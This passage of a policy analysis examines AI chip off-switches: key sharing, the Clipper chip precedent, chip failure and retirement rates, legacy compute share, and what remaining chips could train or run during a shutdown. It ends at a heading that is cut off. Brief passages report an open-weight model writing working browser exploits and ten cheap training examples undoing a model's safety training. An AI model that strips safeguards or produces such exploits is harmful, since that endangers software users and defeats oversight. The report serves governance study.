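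The most direct way to reassure foreign buyers is to share the keys among states and let a licence from any one of them keep a chip running. This would reassure France or India if it held a key, but Washington could then no longer stop that country's chips without its consent. Any arrangement that really reassures foreign buyers also makes the switch harder to use without their agreement. That suits a treaty but defeats the purpose of a unilateral American shutdown.

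### The Clipper chip and abuse of the keys

Much of this argument already took place in the 1990s, over the Clipper chip. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications, but kept a copy of the keys so that law enforcement could listen in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other privacy advocates objected that the government might abuse this access and that criminals might gain it too. The government dropped the scheme after a public backlash. NVIDIA considers this the clearest precedent for what would go wrong with a kill switch.

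The best-known technical failure came to light in 1994, when the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could attach a forged version of the data that law enforcement needed to find the right key. The only protection was a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could find one that worked by trying them all. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the government could not read. An off-switch would fail in a similar way if the chip accepted forged licences. Petrie's design uses full digital signatures, which nobody can guess in this way, but Blaze's discovery is still a good reason to let outsiders examine such a design before anyone manufactures it.

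The Action Fund argues that location verification is not another Clipper chip because it needs no new hardware, it cannot read anyone's data, and companies rather than a secret government programme would run it. An off-switch would meet only some of these conditions. Petrie's security blocks could not read data, and the scheme could be public, but it would need special hardware and would work only if the holder did not control it. Unlike those blocks, FlexHEG's guarantee processor would have access to data.

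The remaining danger is that a government would use the keys for purposes nobody had agreed to, such as refusing licences to a newspaper, a rival party's donors or a company that would not hand over its customers' records. Shared keys and FlexHEG's baseline ruleset would make this harder, but they have to be in place before the chips are sold, because a government with sole control of the keys has no strong reason to give it up.

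### Makers outside the agreement

An American mandate would not bind Chinese chipmakers and might push buyers towards them. The two best known are Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips, and Cambricon, a smaller specialist in Beijing. In September 2025 Huawei published a roadmap with a new Ascend generation in each of the following three years, the last due at the end of 2028, so it will be selling several chips without a foreign-controlled switch before American hardware switches could arrive.

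The Action Fund answers that China cannot currently meet world demand, and Chinese companies' production plans support this. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026 and Cambricon about 500,000 accelerators. If both had met their targets and every chip had equalled an H100, which is a generous assumption, they would have produced 1.1 million H100e, a little over 4% of the roughly 25 million the world added in 2026.

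Four per cent is too little to draw many foreign buyers away from Nvidia, but it is enough to matter for a shutdown, because 1.1 million H100e would fill eleven clusters of 100,000 each. The share could also grow quickly if foreign customers paid extra for chips that Washington could not stop.

The United States has some influence over how many of these chips are made, but not over their design. The MATCH Act would restrict the equipment that Chinese factories need, and the new Commerce rule makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere. These measures would reduce the number of chips outside the system, but they would also give China more reason to build its own supply chain. Putting an off-switch in the chips would require an agreement with Beijing, which would presumably insist on holding its own keys.

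### Buying ahead of a rule

Chinese companies have repeatedly stocked up on chips when they expected American restrictions. In May 2020 the United States barred foundries from using American technology to make Huawei's chips but gave them 120 days to deliver existing orders, and Huawei hurried to collect whatever TSMC could finish in time. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia GPUs for 2024. The Information reported that Chinese firms ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20s in the first three months of 2025.

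Much of what buyers ordered never arrived. New rules in October 2023 blocked sales of the A800 before most of the 2024 deliveries. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter when the US government blocked further sales in April 2025. Buyers respond quickly to a warning, but they can stockpile only what factories can make before the restrictions take effect.

A rush to avoid off-switches would differ in some ways from a rush to beat export controls. Buyers facing export controls expected to lose their supply, while buyers facing a mandate could still buy chips, but with off-switches. Stockpiling GPUs is a poor investment for a cloud company that intends to obey the rules, since next year's chips will do more work for the same money and electricity. A government that thinks it may one day break an agreement would have more reason to stockpile, and it might need only tens of thousands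 of chips.

Ordinary purchases during the notice period would probably matter more than hoarding. If purchases stayed at the current rate of about 9 million H100e a quarter, a year's notice would add about 36 million H100e of chips without a switch.

A government can shorten the notice it gives before a rule takes effect. The Commerce Department's November rule was due to take effect on the day it was published. But no one can comply with an off-switch mandate until chips with an off-switch exist, so an immediate mandate would amount to a ban on sales for a year or more. It would be more practical to record where the last chips without an off-switch go. The March text of the Chip Security Act allows Commerce to keep a register of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that Congress should make the register compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify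 a treaty.

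## How quickly new chips displace old ones

After chips with an off-switch go on sale, legacy chips' share of computing power shrinks in three ways. Some chips break down (failure). Owners take others out of service because newer chips do the same work more cheaply (retirement). The rest become a smaller part of a growing total (dilution). Dilution removes no chips from use, though people often group it with the other two as turnover. Premise 2 of the argument, that legacy chips will stay in use for years after switchable chips appear, can therefore be true of the number of legacy chips even while their share of computing power collapses.

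### How often chips fail

The most widely quoted failure rate comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days of that training run, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory. TrendForce, a market research firm, passed on a calculation that scales those 220 events up to a full year:

220 ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

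The same calculation gives losses of about 27% after three years. If that were right, failure alone would remove more than two million of today's 25 million AI chips every year.

But Meta counted interruptions, and most interruptions do not result in a dead chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper about restarting training runs quickly, distinguishes two kinds of failure. After a "hardware-operable failure", training can resume on the same GPUs with no reset, repair or replacement. A "fatal failure" requires one of those three, so a reset may fix even a fatal failure. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, engineers resolved 22.7% of failures by restarting on the same hardware. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73%. That range is too wide to convert interruptions into dead chips reliably, so it is better to count the chips that operators replaced.

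The best public data on this come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 errors on 848 A100 and A40 GPUs over 855 days, or about 75 per GPU. The average is high mainly because one GPU produced 99% of the 38,905 errors of a single type, which occurred on only four GPUs. In one case, an error repeated for 17 days because nobody reset the chip. The most serious memory faults affected six GPUs, which the operators probably replaced.

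Recent chips can also repair themselves to some extent. When a row of memory goes bad, the chip substitutes a spare row at the next reset. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, found that such mechanisms dealt with 92% of the uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's H100s.

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Delta's operators physically replaced six cards, four among 448 A100s observed for 895 days and two among 608 H100s observed for 146 days. These counts give annual replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, which are statistically compatible with a true rate of anything from 0.1% to 3% a year.

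Delta's chips may also fail less often than those in a commercial cluster running at full load, because they are liquid-cooled and were busy about half the time. The older V100s at Oak Ridge National Laboratory are some evidence that chips can withstand heavy use. Zeoli notes that the laboratory ran 27,756 of them at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% ever had an uncorrectable memory error of the most common kind. But chips can fail in other ways, and the H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100.

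The main evidence for much shorter chip lifespans comes from Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge machine that had 18,688 GPUs and ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites an analysis that found these GPUs lasted only about 2.8 years on average, and therefore assumes that 30% of computing power wears out each year. However, some of Titan's original GPUs failed much earlier than expected, and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. This suggests a problem with the original batch more than a short lifespan for GPUs in general. A similar defect in a popular modern chip could remove many legacy chips, but a shutdown plan can't rely on that happening.

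Probably less than 1% of chips fail each year, or perhaps a few per cent under hard use. At 1%, the world would lose about 250,000 of its 25 million chips a year, while chipmakers added about 10 million in 2026.

### When owners retire working chips

The usual evidence for when chips are retired is the period over which companies depreciate their servers. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over its expected useful life. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs its owner $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. A longer assumed life raises reported profits without changing anything in the data centre.

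Most large companies assume their servers will last four to six years. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry thinks these periods are much too long, because Nvidia brings out a better chip every 12 to 18 months. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answers that better software keeps old hardware productive. Analysts at Alpine Macro made the same point about Nvidia's A100 chip, then five years old, according to Fortune (2025).

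Even if Burry is right about the accounting, premise 2 is unaffected. Rajgopal stresses that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounting is correct or that the investment paid off. But bad accounting or a bad investment does not take chips out of use either, because an owner who has already paid for a chip will keep running it as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

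An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in 2023. By December 2025 it cost about $2.10 and an A100 about $1.35, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), which concluded that prices did not support the industry's claim that old chips find profitable new uses. Most of the market then expected rents for Hopper chips such as the H100 to keep falling as the newer Blackwell chips arrived, but one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

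Even the low rental prices of 2025 were well above the cost of keeping a chip running. Zeoli puts that cost at about $0.40 an hour for an A100, of which $0.05 is power and the rest is space in a data centre. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and the chip now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. If rents kept falling at that rate from $1.30, the middle of that range, they would reach $0.40 in about six years, when the A100 would be twelve years old. The cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs to 2029, so it evidently expects demand to last for some of that time.

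The arrival of Vera Rubin could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips, as Duprey (2026) points out in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*. An owner who cannot get more electricity also has a reason to remove chips that are still profitable, because better chips could earn more from the same power. By the specifications in Epoch AI's sales data, the same power supports about 1.8 times as much computing on H100s as on A100s, and the gap is wider for newer generations.

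The ages at which cloud companies have actually retired chips are higher than most accounting lives:

| Chip | Age and status, as Zeoli reports |
|---|---|
| Nvidia K80 | Google and Microsoft withdrew it at about seven years |
| Nvidia V100 | Microsoft withdrew it in September 2025, at eight years |
| Nvidia P100 | Google withdrew the last in September 2026, at nine years |
| Google TPUs | Still fully used at seven and eight years, according to Google |
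| Nvidia A100 | Six years old and still fully used, according to Nvidia |

None of these chips were withdrawn because they had stopped working. Mentions of chips in research papers follow a similar pattern. Air Street Press projects that mentions of the A100 will be flat in 2026 and that those of the V100 and P100 will fall by about a third. The K80 has almost disappeared. These figures suggest a working life of seven to nine years, compared with the three to six that Epoch AI considers typical. But cloud companies bought the K80 and P100 in small numbers by today's standards, so those chips may be a poor guide to how long owners will keep millions of H100s.

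A retired chip may still be used elsewhere. A company that replaces its A100s can sell them, most likely to buyers who can't get anything newer. A shutdown would therefore have to account for retired chips until they are destroyed or stop working.

### How fast the total grows

How quickly new chips dilute the share of old ones depends on how fast total computing power grows. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at the current rate, growth in the total will approach 2.5-fold a year too. An older Epoch AI estimate was that the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge of 2023.

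Because the total computing power of AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, chips less than two years old would provide 84% of it even if no chip ever failed.

The A100 shows roughly how new chips reduce old chips' share of computing power. Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s. They made up most of the AI computing power that Epoch AI recorded for that year, but only about 1% of the world total by the end of 2025, even though about 99% of them would still have been working at Delta's failure rate.

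### A model of the legacy share

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has an off-switch. Let *G* be the factor by which the world's total computing power grows each year, and *s(t)* the fraction of legacy chips still working and in use after *t* years. Then

legacy share after *t* years = *s(t)* ÷ *G*^*t*

The table uses *G* = 2.5. Its second column assumes that no legacy chip ever fails or retires. The other two assume that chips last five years on average and that an old chip is as likely as a new one to fail or retire in the next year, so *s(t)* = e^(−*t*/5).

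| Years after every new chip has a switch | Legacy share, no losses | Legacy share, five-year average life | Legacy stock left, five-year average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 82% |
| 2 | 16% | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 3.5% | 55% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 37% |

After three years, legacy chips make up a small minority of the world's computing power, whether or not any have been lost. But most of the chips themselves remain. More than half are left if their average life is five years, and all of them are if there are no losses.

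Gomes uses one of these measures, and Scher and colleagues use the other. At present growth rates, the share that Gomes relies on would shrink very quickly, but his comparison with leaded petrol is weaker than it looks. Countries got rid of the cars that needed leaded petrol mainly by waiting for owners to scrap them. With AI chips, growth in the total number accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in the old chips' share, even if the average chip lasts only five years, and that growth doesn't take any old chips out of use.

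The legacy share also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year because they had 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. If the world's stock grows in the same way, the legacy share of chips will fall much more slowly than the legacy share of computing power, to 63% after one year, 39% after two and 24% after three. An inspector who has to visit or check individual chips would still have many old ones to deal with.

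The next table gives the number of years until the legacy share falls to 10% at different growth rates and levels of losses, to show which of the two matters more.

| Growth of the total per year | 0.5% fail a year, no retirement | Average life of five years | 30% annual loss rate, as on Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 1.2-fold | 12 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
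| None | Centuries | 12 | 7.7 |

At today's growth rate, the lifetime of a chip has little effect on how quickly old chips' share shrinks. If chips were as fragile as Titan's instead of almost indestructible, the shift would happen only about seven months sooner. If growth slowed to 1.2-fold a year, the same difference in durability would speed it up by more than seven years, and the dispute over depreciation would matter a great deal for a shutdown.

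The row with no growth has a second use. The *number* of legacy chips depends only on how many there were at the start and how fast they disappear, so that row also gives the time until 90% of them are gone, whatever the growth rate. Someone who thinks the danger lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips should expect to wait 12 years with an average life of five years, and far longer if failure is the only thing removing them. ("Centuries" follows from the arithmetic and is not a forecast, since solder, capacitors and connectors all age eventually.)

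A firmware retrofit would help on either view. A retrofitted chip stays in its rack but no longer counts as a legacy chip, so in the model it has the same effect as a chip that fails.

### Late starts and incomplete coverage

Until switchable chips begin to ship, every new chip adds to the legacy stock. At 2.5-fold growth, a delay of two years multiplies that stock by 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Starting from 45 million H100e in December 2026 and assuming that no chips are lost, the delays discussed earlier for firmware and hardware switches give roughly the following results:

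| All new chips have a switch from | Legacy stock at 2.5-fold growth | Share falls to 10% in | Legacy stock at 1.5-fold growth | Share falls to 10% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 113 million H100e | 2030 | 68 million H100e | 2033 |
| End of 2028 | 281 million H100e | 2031 | 101 million H100e | 2034 |
| End of 2030 | 1,760 million H100e | 2033 | 228 million H100e | 2036 |

The largest of these stocks is hard to believe. The biggest sites now run about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, so 1,760 million H100e would need 1,600 gigawatts at today's efficiency, close to half the electricity the world uses. New chips will be more efficient, but growth will probably have to slow well before the stock gets that large. Slower growth would leave far fewer legacy chips, but they would remain a large share of the total for longer.

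Delay affects the size of the legacy stock more than chip lifetimes do. At current growth rates, waiting one more year adds one and a half times the existing stock. If chips last five years on average, failure and retirement would take about four and a half years to undo that increase.

The tables also assume that every new chip has a switch. If only a fraction *c* of new computing power is switchable, the unswitchable share becomes

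(1 − *c*) + *c* × *s(t)* ÷ *G*^*t*

The last part shrinks towards zero, but 1 − *c* does not change. Because 72% of new computing power stays in the United States, a law that covered only American exports would reach at most about 28% of new computing power, and the unswitchable share would never fall below 72%.

Suppose instead that the only makers outside the system are Chinese and that they supply 4% of new computing power, the rough upper estimate for Huawei and Cambricon in 2026. The unswitchable share would be about 10% after three years and would settle near 4%. But total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, so after about three and a half years these makers would have added as much unswitchable computing power as the whole world had when the rule began. From then on, even if every old chip had died, the unswitchable stock would be larger than when the rule began and still growing.

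So *c* matters most in the long run. Lifetimes and delays affect how long it takes for the number of chips without a switch to start falling permanently, but that decline never begins if a few per cent of new chips lack a switch and growth continues.

### What happens if chip production stops

Some shutdown proposals would also stop the production of AI chips. That would end both the growth in computing power and the dilution of legacy chips by new ones. If governments stopped production today, every AI chip would be a legacy chip, and no switchable ones would be made. If they stopped it two years after switches became universal in new chips, the legacy share would stay at about 16%, because old and new chips would go out of use at the same rate.

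From that point, only failure and retirement reduce the stock. With an average life of five years and a constant risk, half of the chips would remain after 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5 years. The estimate is very sensitive to the rate of loss:

| Annual loss rate | Where the rate comes from | Half are gone after | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Roughly the replacement rate at Delta | More than a century | 98% | 95% |
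| 3% | Upper end of the range for Delta's H100s | 23 years | 86% | 74% |
| 9% | Meta's interruptions, misread as dead chips | 7.7 years | 64% | 41% |
| 20% | Average life of five years | 3.5 years | 37% | 14% |
| 30% | Titan | 2.3 years | 22% | 5% |

Lifetimes, which barely affect the legacy share while the industry is growing, now decide almost everything.

The number of chips still working during a halt also depends on how failures are spread over time. If every chip failed at exactly five years old, about three-quarters would survive the first 3.5 years of a halt, because most of the stock is so young, but none would survive beyond the fifth year. If chips instead faced a constant risk of failure, more would fail early, but about 2% would still work after 20 years, which is roughly 800,000 H100e from today's stock. These long-lived chips are the greater worry for a pause that might last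 decades.

If chip production stopped, the average chip would probably last longer than five years. The five-year average makes sense only if owners replace working chips with better ones, and in a halt there would be no better ones. In the 2026 shortage, a milder case, rents for older chips rose and customers signed long contracts for hardware they might otherwise have dropped. Owners could also run chips more gently and take parts from broken servers. However, a ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips, and manufacturers might stop supplying spare parts and software updates. Overall, annual loss rates of 0.5% to 3% seem closer to the truth than 20%, at least for the first decade, and at those rates most of the legacy chips would still work when it ended.

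Governments could avoid some of this conflict by allowing factories to make switchable chips only as replacements. For each new chip, an owner would hand over legacy chips of equal computing power for destruction, so the world's total computing power would stay the same. At the current output of about 9 million H100e a quarter, factories could replace the existing stock of 45 million H100e in five quarters. If growth continued until the program began, a later start would not make replacement take much longer, because output grows along with the stock.

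Replacing 45 million H100e would take about 18 million Blackwell-class chips, which would cost between $590 billion and $760 billion at the $33,000 to $42,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes. That is comparable to the roughly $670 billion that the four largest buyers planned to spend on capital investment in 2026 alone, by Zeoli's count. However, owners would get no additional computing power for the money, and they would give up old chips that still earn several times what they cost to run. The swap would also work only for chips whose owners admitted to having them.

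## What the remaining chips could still do

If the world's computing power keeps growing at its present rate, legacy chips will make up only about 1% of it five years after all new chips start to have an off-switch, even if every legacy chip still works. Premise 3 is that the remaining legacy chips will be enough to continue whatever activity governments want to stop. To test it, we need an absolute number of chips and a particular activity.

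### From chips to training runs

Suppose a shutdown went much further and really did stop 99% of a stock of 20 million H100e, which is roughly what the world had at the end of 2025. That would leave 200,000 H100e. The time they need for a training run is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

At the H100's peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, the remaining chips together perform 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about two weeks. According to Epoch AI, the first known model trained with more compute than that was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

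At the other extreme are 16 H100s, which fit in two servers:

| Size of the training run | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 42 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 3 days | 3.5 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 9.5 months | 2 weeks |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2,500 years | 4 years | 10 weeks |
| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6,400 years | 10 years | 6 months |

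With 10^22 FLOP, a developer can train a small language model with one or two billion weights. The last two rows are estimates for the largest known training runs. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and suggests that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. Developers rarely publish such figures, so both estimates could be far from the true values.

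The number of GPUs used provides a rough check on the two estimates. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 250,000 H100e. If the run lasted three months at 40% utilisation, it used about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which falls between them. The cluster would be about 0.6% of today's 45 million H100e.

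So 1% can be enough for a frontier training run, if one holder has all of it and can make it work together.

### How much each activity needs

OpenAI is the best guide to how many chips are needed for research and for running models at scale, because it is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half went to research and development, including training, and the other half served around a billion users.

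| Activity | H100e needed | Share of today's 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| New training run of 10^27 FLOP in three months | 320,000 | 0.7% |
| The same training run in a year | 80,000 | 0.2% |
| Research and development on OpenAI's 2025 scale | About 870,000 | 1.9% |
| Twenty small experiments a year, 10^22 FLOP each | 16 | Under 0.0001% |
| Running models for a billion users | About 870,000 | 1.9% |
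| Running models for a million users, at the same ratio | About 900 | 0.002% |
| Running one copy of a large open-weight model | About 8 | Under 0.0001% |

The computing power needed for research is the hardest of these to estimate. OpenAI's 870,000 H100e reflects how much a rich company chose to use, and SpaceXAI used about 615,000 for all its work. A researcher with 16 H100s can still test ideas on small models, so a shutdown could make research much slower without ending it.

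A shutdown aimed only at the leading developers would leave most chips running. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation in total, assuming that chips take three months to install. More than 60% of that computing power was therefore used for other things, such as choosing what people see on Instagram or running other companies' models. Many of the chips doing this work are the same Nvidia GPUs that the leading developers use for training.

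### What a downloadable model can already do

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a large one. Its recommended set-up is a single server with eight H200 GPUs, according to freeCodeCamp's *GPT-5.4 vs GLM-5*, though compressing the weights lets it run on less hardware. If a later model in the family needs about the same set-up, 200,000 H100e could run 25,000 copies.

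In autumn 2026 Epoch AI tested what such a model can do, using GLM 5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Attacks on Google's Chrome failed, despite around $100,000 of spending.

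The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after preparation and testing are done. Preparation and early testing brought the total for Firefox to over $100,000, and Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that the latest attacks relied on. Still, each additional attack needs very little hardware. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour per H100, $1,000 rents an eight-GPU server for about two days.

Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities and finds an average lag of four months on Epoch's general index since January 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures a lag of four to seven months. If a shutdown began today, anyone who had downloaded these models would therefore still have AI about half a year behind the frontier.

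Holders can also change these models cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The researchers ran that experiment on a closed model through its developer's own service, but they also undid the safety training of an open-weight model.

Premise 3 is therefore true of running existing models at any realistic legacy share. No plan that leaves a few thousand servers working can stop people from running a model they already have. Gomes adds, however, that being able to run somebody else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train its own.

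### How better algorithms stretch a fixed stock

Here, an algorithm means a method for building and training a model. If a better method produces an equally capable model with a third of the FLOP, 200,000 chips can do what used to take 600,000.

In the best-known measurement, Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold starts slightly above that. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI, but part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware.

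The next table gives the number of H100e needed to match a 10^27 FLOP training run of today in three months, as algorithms improve:

| Yearly gain | Today | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 320,000 | 210,000 | 95,000 | 42,000 |
| 3-fold | 320,000 | 110,000 | 12,000 | 1,300 |
| 10-fold | 320,000 | 32,000 | 320 | 3 |

The last entry is absurd, since three chips could not hold a model of that kind in memory. That is a good reason to doubt that gains of 10-fold a year could continue for five years.

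But even modest improvements in algorithms would easily make up for the loss of old chips. If each year the stock of old chips shrank by a fifth and algorithms became three times as efficient, the remaining chips could together do 2.4 times as much as the year before.

Better algorithms also affect how long a holder of the remaining chips should train a model. Companies don't usually train a model for years, because a run that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI has modelled this trade-off. If algorithms improve by a factor of *g* a year, chips don't improve, and a run can't adopt new algorithms after it starts, the best run lasts 1 ÷ ln *g* years. At *g* = 3 that is 11 months. Suppose somebody with 16 H100s wanted to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves with today's algorithms. Waiting 18 months and then training for 11 would take about two and a half years in total,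 while starting now would take five.

### Whether the gains would continue during a shutdown

All of this assumes that algorithms would go on improving, and researchers disagree about how much that depends on large experiments.

The leading companies behave as though progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 computing went into research and experiments, and a minority into final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called such experiments essential before a company commits to an expensive training run. If progress in algorithms does depend on such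 work, a ban on large experiments would slow that progress as well.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help large models much more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It found that small models had improved far more slowly, which is another reason a holder with 16 chips shouldn't count on a threefold gain each year.

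DeepSeek trained its R1 model under American export controls with at most about 4% of the computing used for Grok-3 a month later. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how far extra researchers could make up for missing computing power. They could largely make up for it in one model, but hardly at all in another that took account of the growing size of frontier experiments.

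AI systems that can do research make this harder to predict. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. If a pause stopped training but let people keep running today's models, researchers could still use those agents to work on better algorithms.

It seems most likely that gains would continue for a year or two, as ideas already known inside the leading companies reached everyone else, and would then slow down. That roughly matches the threefold row in the table above at first, and the 1.5-fold row later.

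### Why scattered chips are hard to use together

A stock of 200,000 H100e can do the work of a cluster of that size only if someone can power the chips, connect them and keep them running. The difficulty of doing this ranges from trivial to serious, depending on who holds the chips.

The cluster would draw about 200 megawatts, as much as roughly 160,000 American homes. A holder with the chips but no suitable building would have to construct one, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time needed for a gigawatt-scale site at about two years. Combining different generations of chips is also inefficient, because in ordinary training the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones.

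The work also takes skilled staff. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Engineers with experience with large training runs can recover quickly from such stops, but there are few of them.

However, many legacy chips are already in buildings with the necessary power, network and staff. Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis, has about 300,000 H100e, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. If a site like that kept running, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in a little over three months. Smugglers took more than twice as much computing power into China, roughly 660,000 H100e, but those chips passed through many dealers to many buyers and would be hard to bring together.

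How the remaining chips are distributed therefore matters as much as how many there are. A single government with 1% of the chips would have a frontier cluster, while the same chips spread across 10,000 companies would be many small research machines. These obstacles matter little for running an existing model, because a single server is enough.

### Training across distant sites

In ordinary training, chips combine their results after every step, often every few seconds, so distant sites need extremely fast links. Large companies can afford these links. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023.

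To train a model over ordinary internet connections, researchers have each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their results. This can cut the traffic between sites by a factor of hundreds, with some loss of efficiency. Each site generally still needs enough memory for the whole model, so home computers can't simply join in training a very large one.

These training runs have been small so far. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs but had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would close in five years. That is a big assumption, because fast growth is easy from a tiny base and each further stage would require someone to supply far more chips.

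Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is easier to spread across distant sites. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate sites can run with little communication. As this stage takes up a larger share of the computing used for training, distance becomes less of an obstacle.

Ansari counts distributed training among the main threats to rules based on computing power. For now, distributed training would help a chip holder with a few large sites much more than it would help many people with one server each.

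### A ban on one violator while others continue

The remaining objection is that old chips fall behind as the frontier advances. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI alone roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for GPT-6 Astra's successor. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts a frontier training run in 2028 at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take 200,000 H100e almost eight years. Better algorithms would not close the gap if the companies at the frontier had them too.

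This objection is strong when the aim is to hold back one violator, even a very large one. Suppose China kept all of the 4 to 5 million H100e it has today, got no more, and used every chip for a single training run. It could complete the 2028 run in about four months. If frontier runs then kept growing fivefold a year, the 2030 run would take about nine years. The existing chips would be enough for a violator of that size to defeat the ban at first, but probably not by the end of the decade.

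A violator that had fallen behind could still do damage, because a model that can attack Firefox keeps that ability even after someone else builds a better one. But the other side would have stronger models for defence. Ament and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI already give defenders early access to their best models to find and fix flaws.

### A full halt

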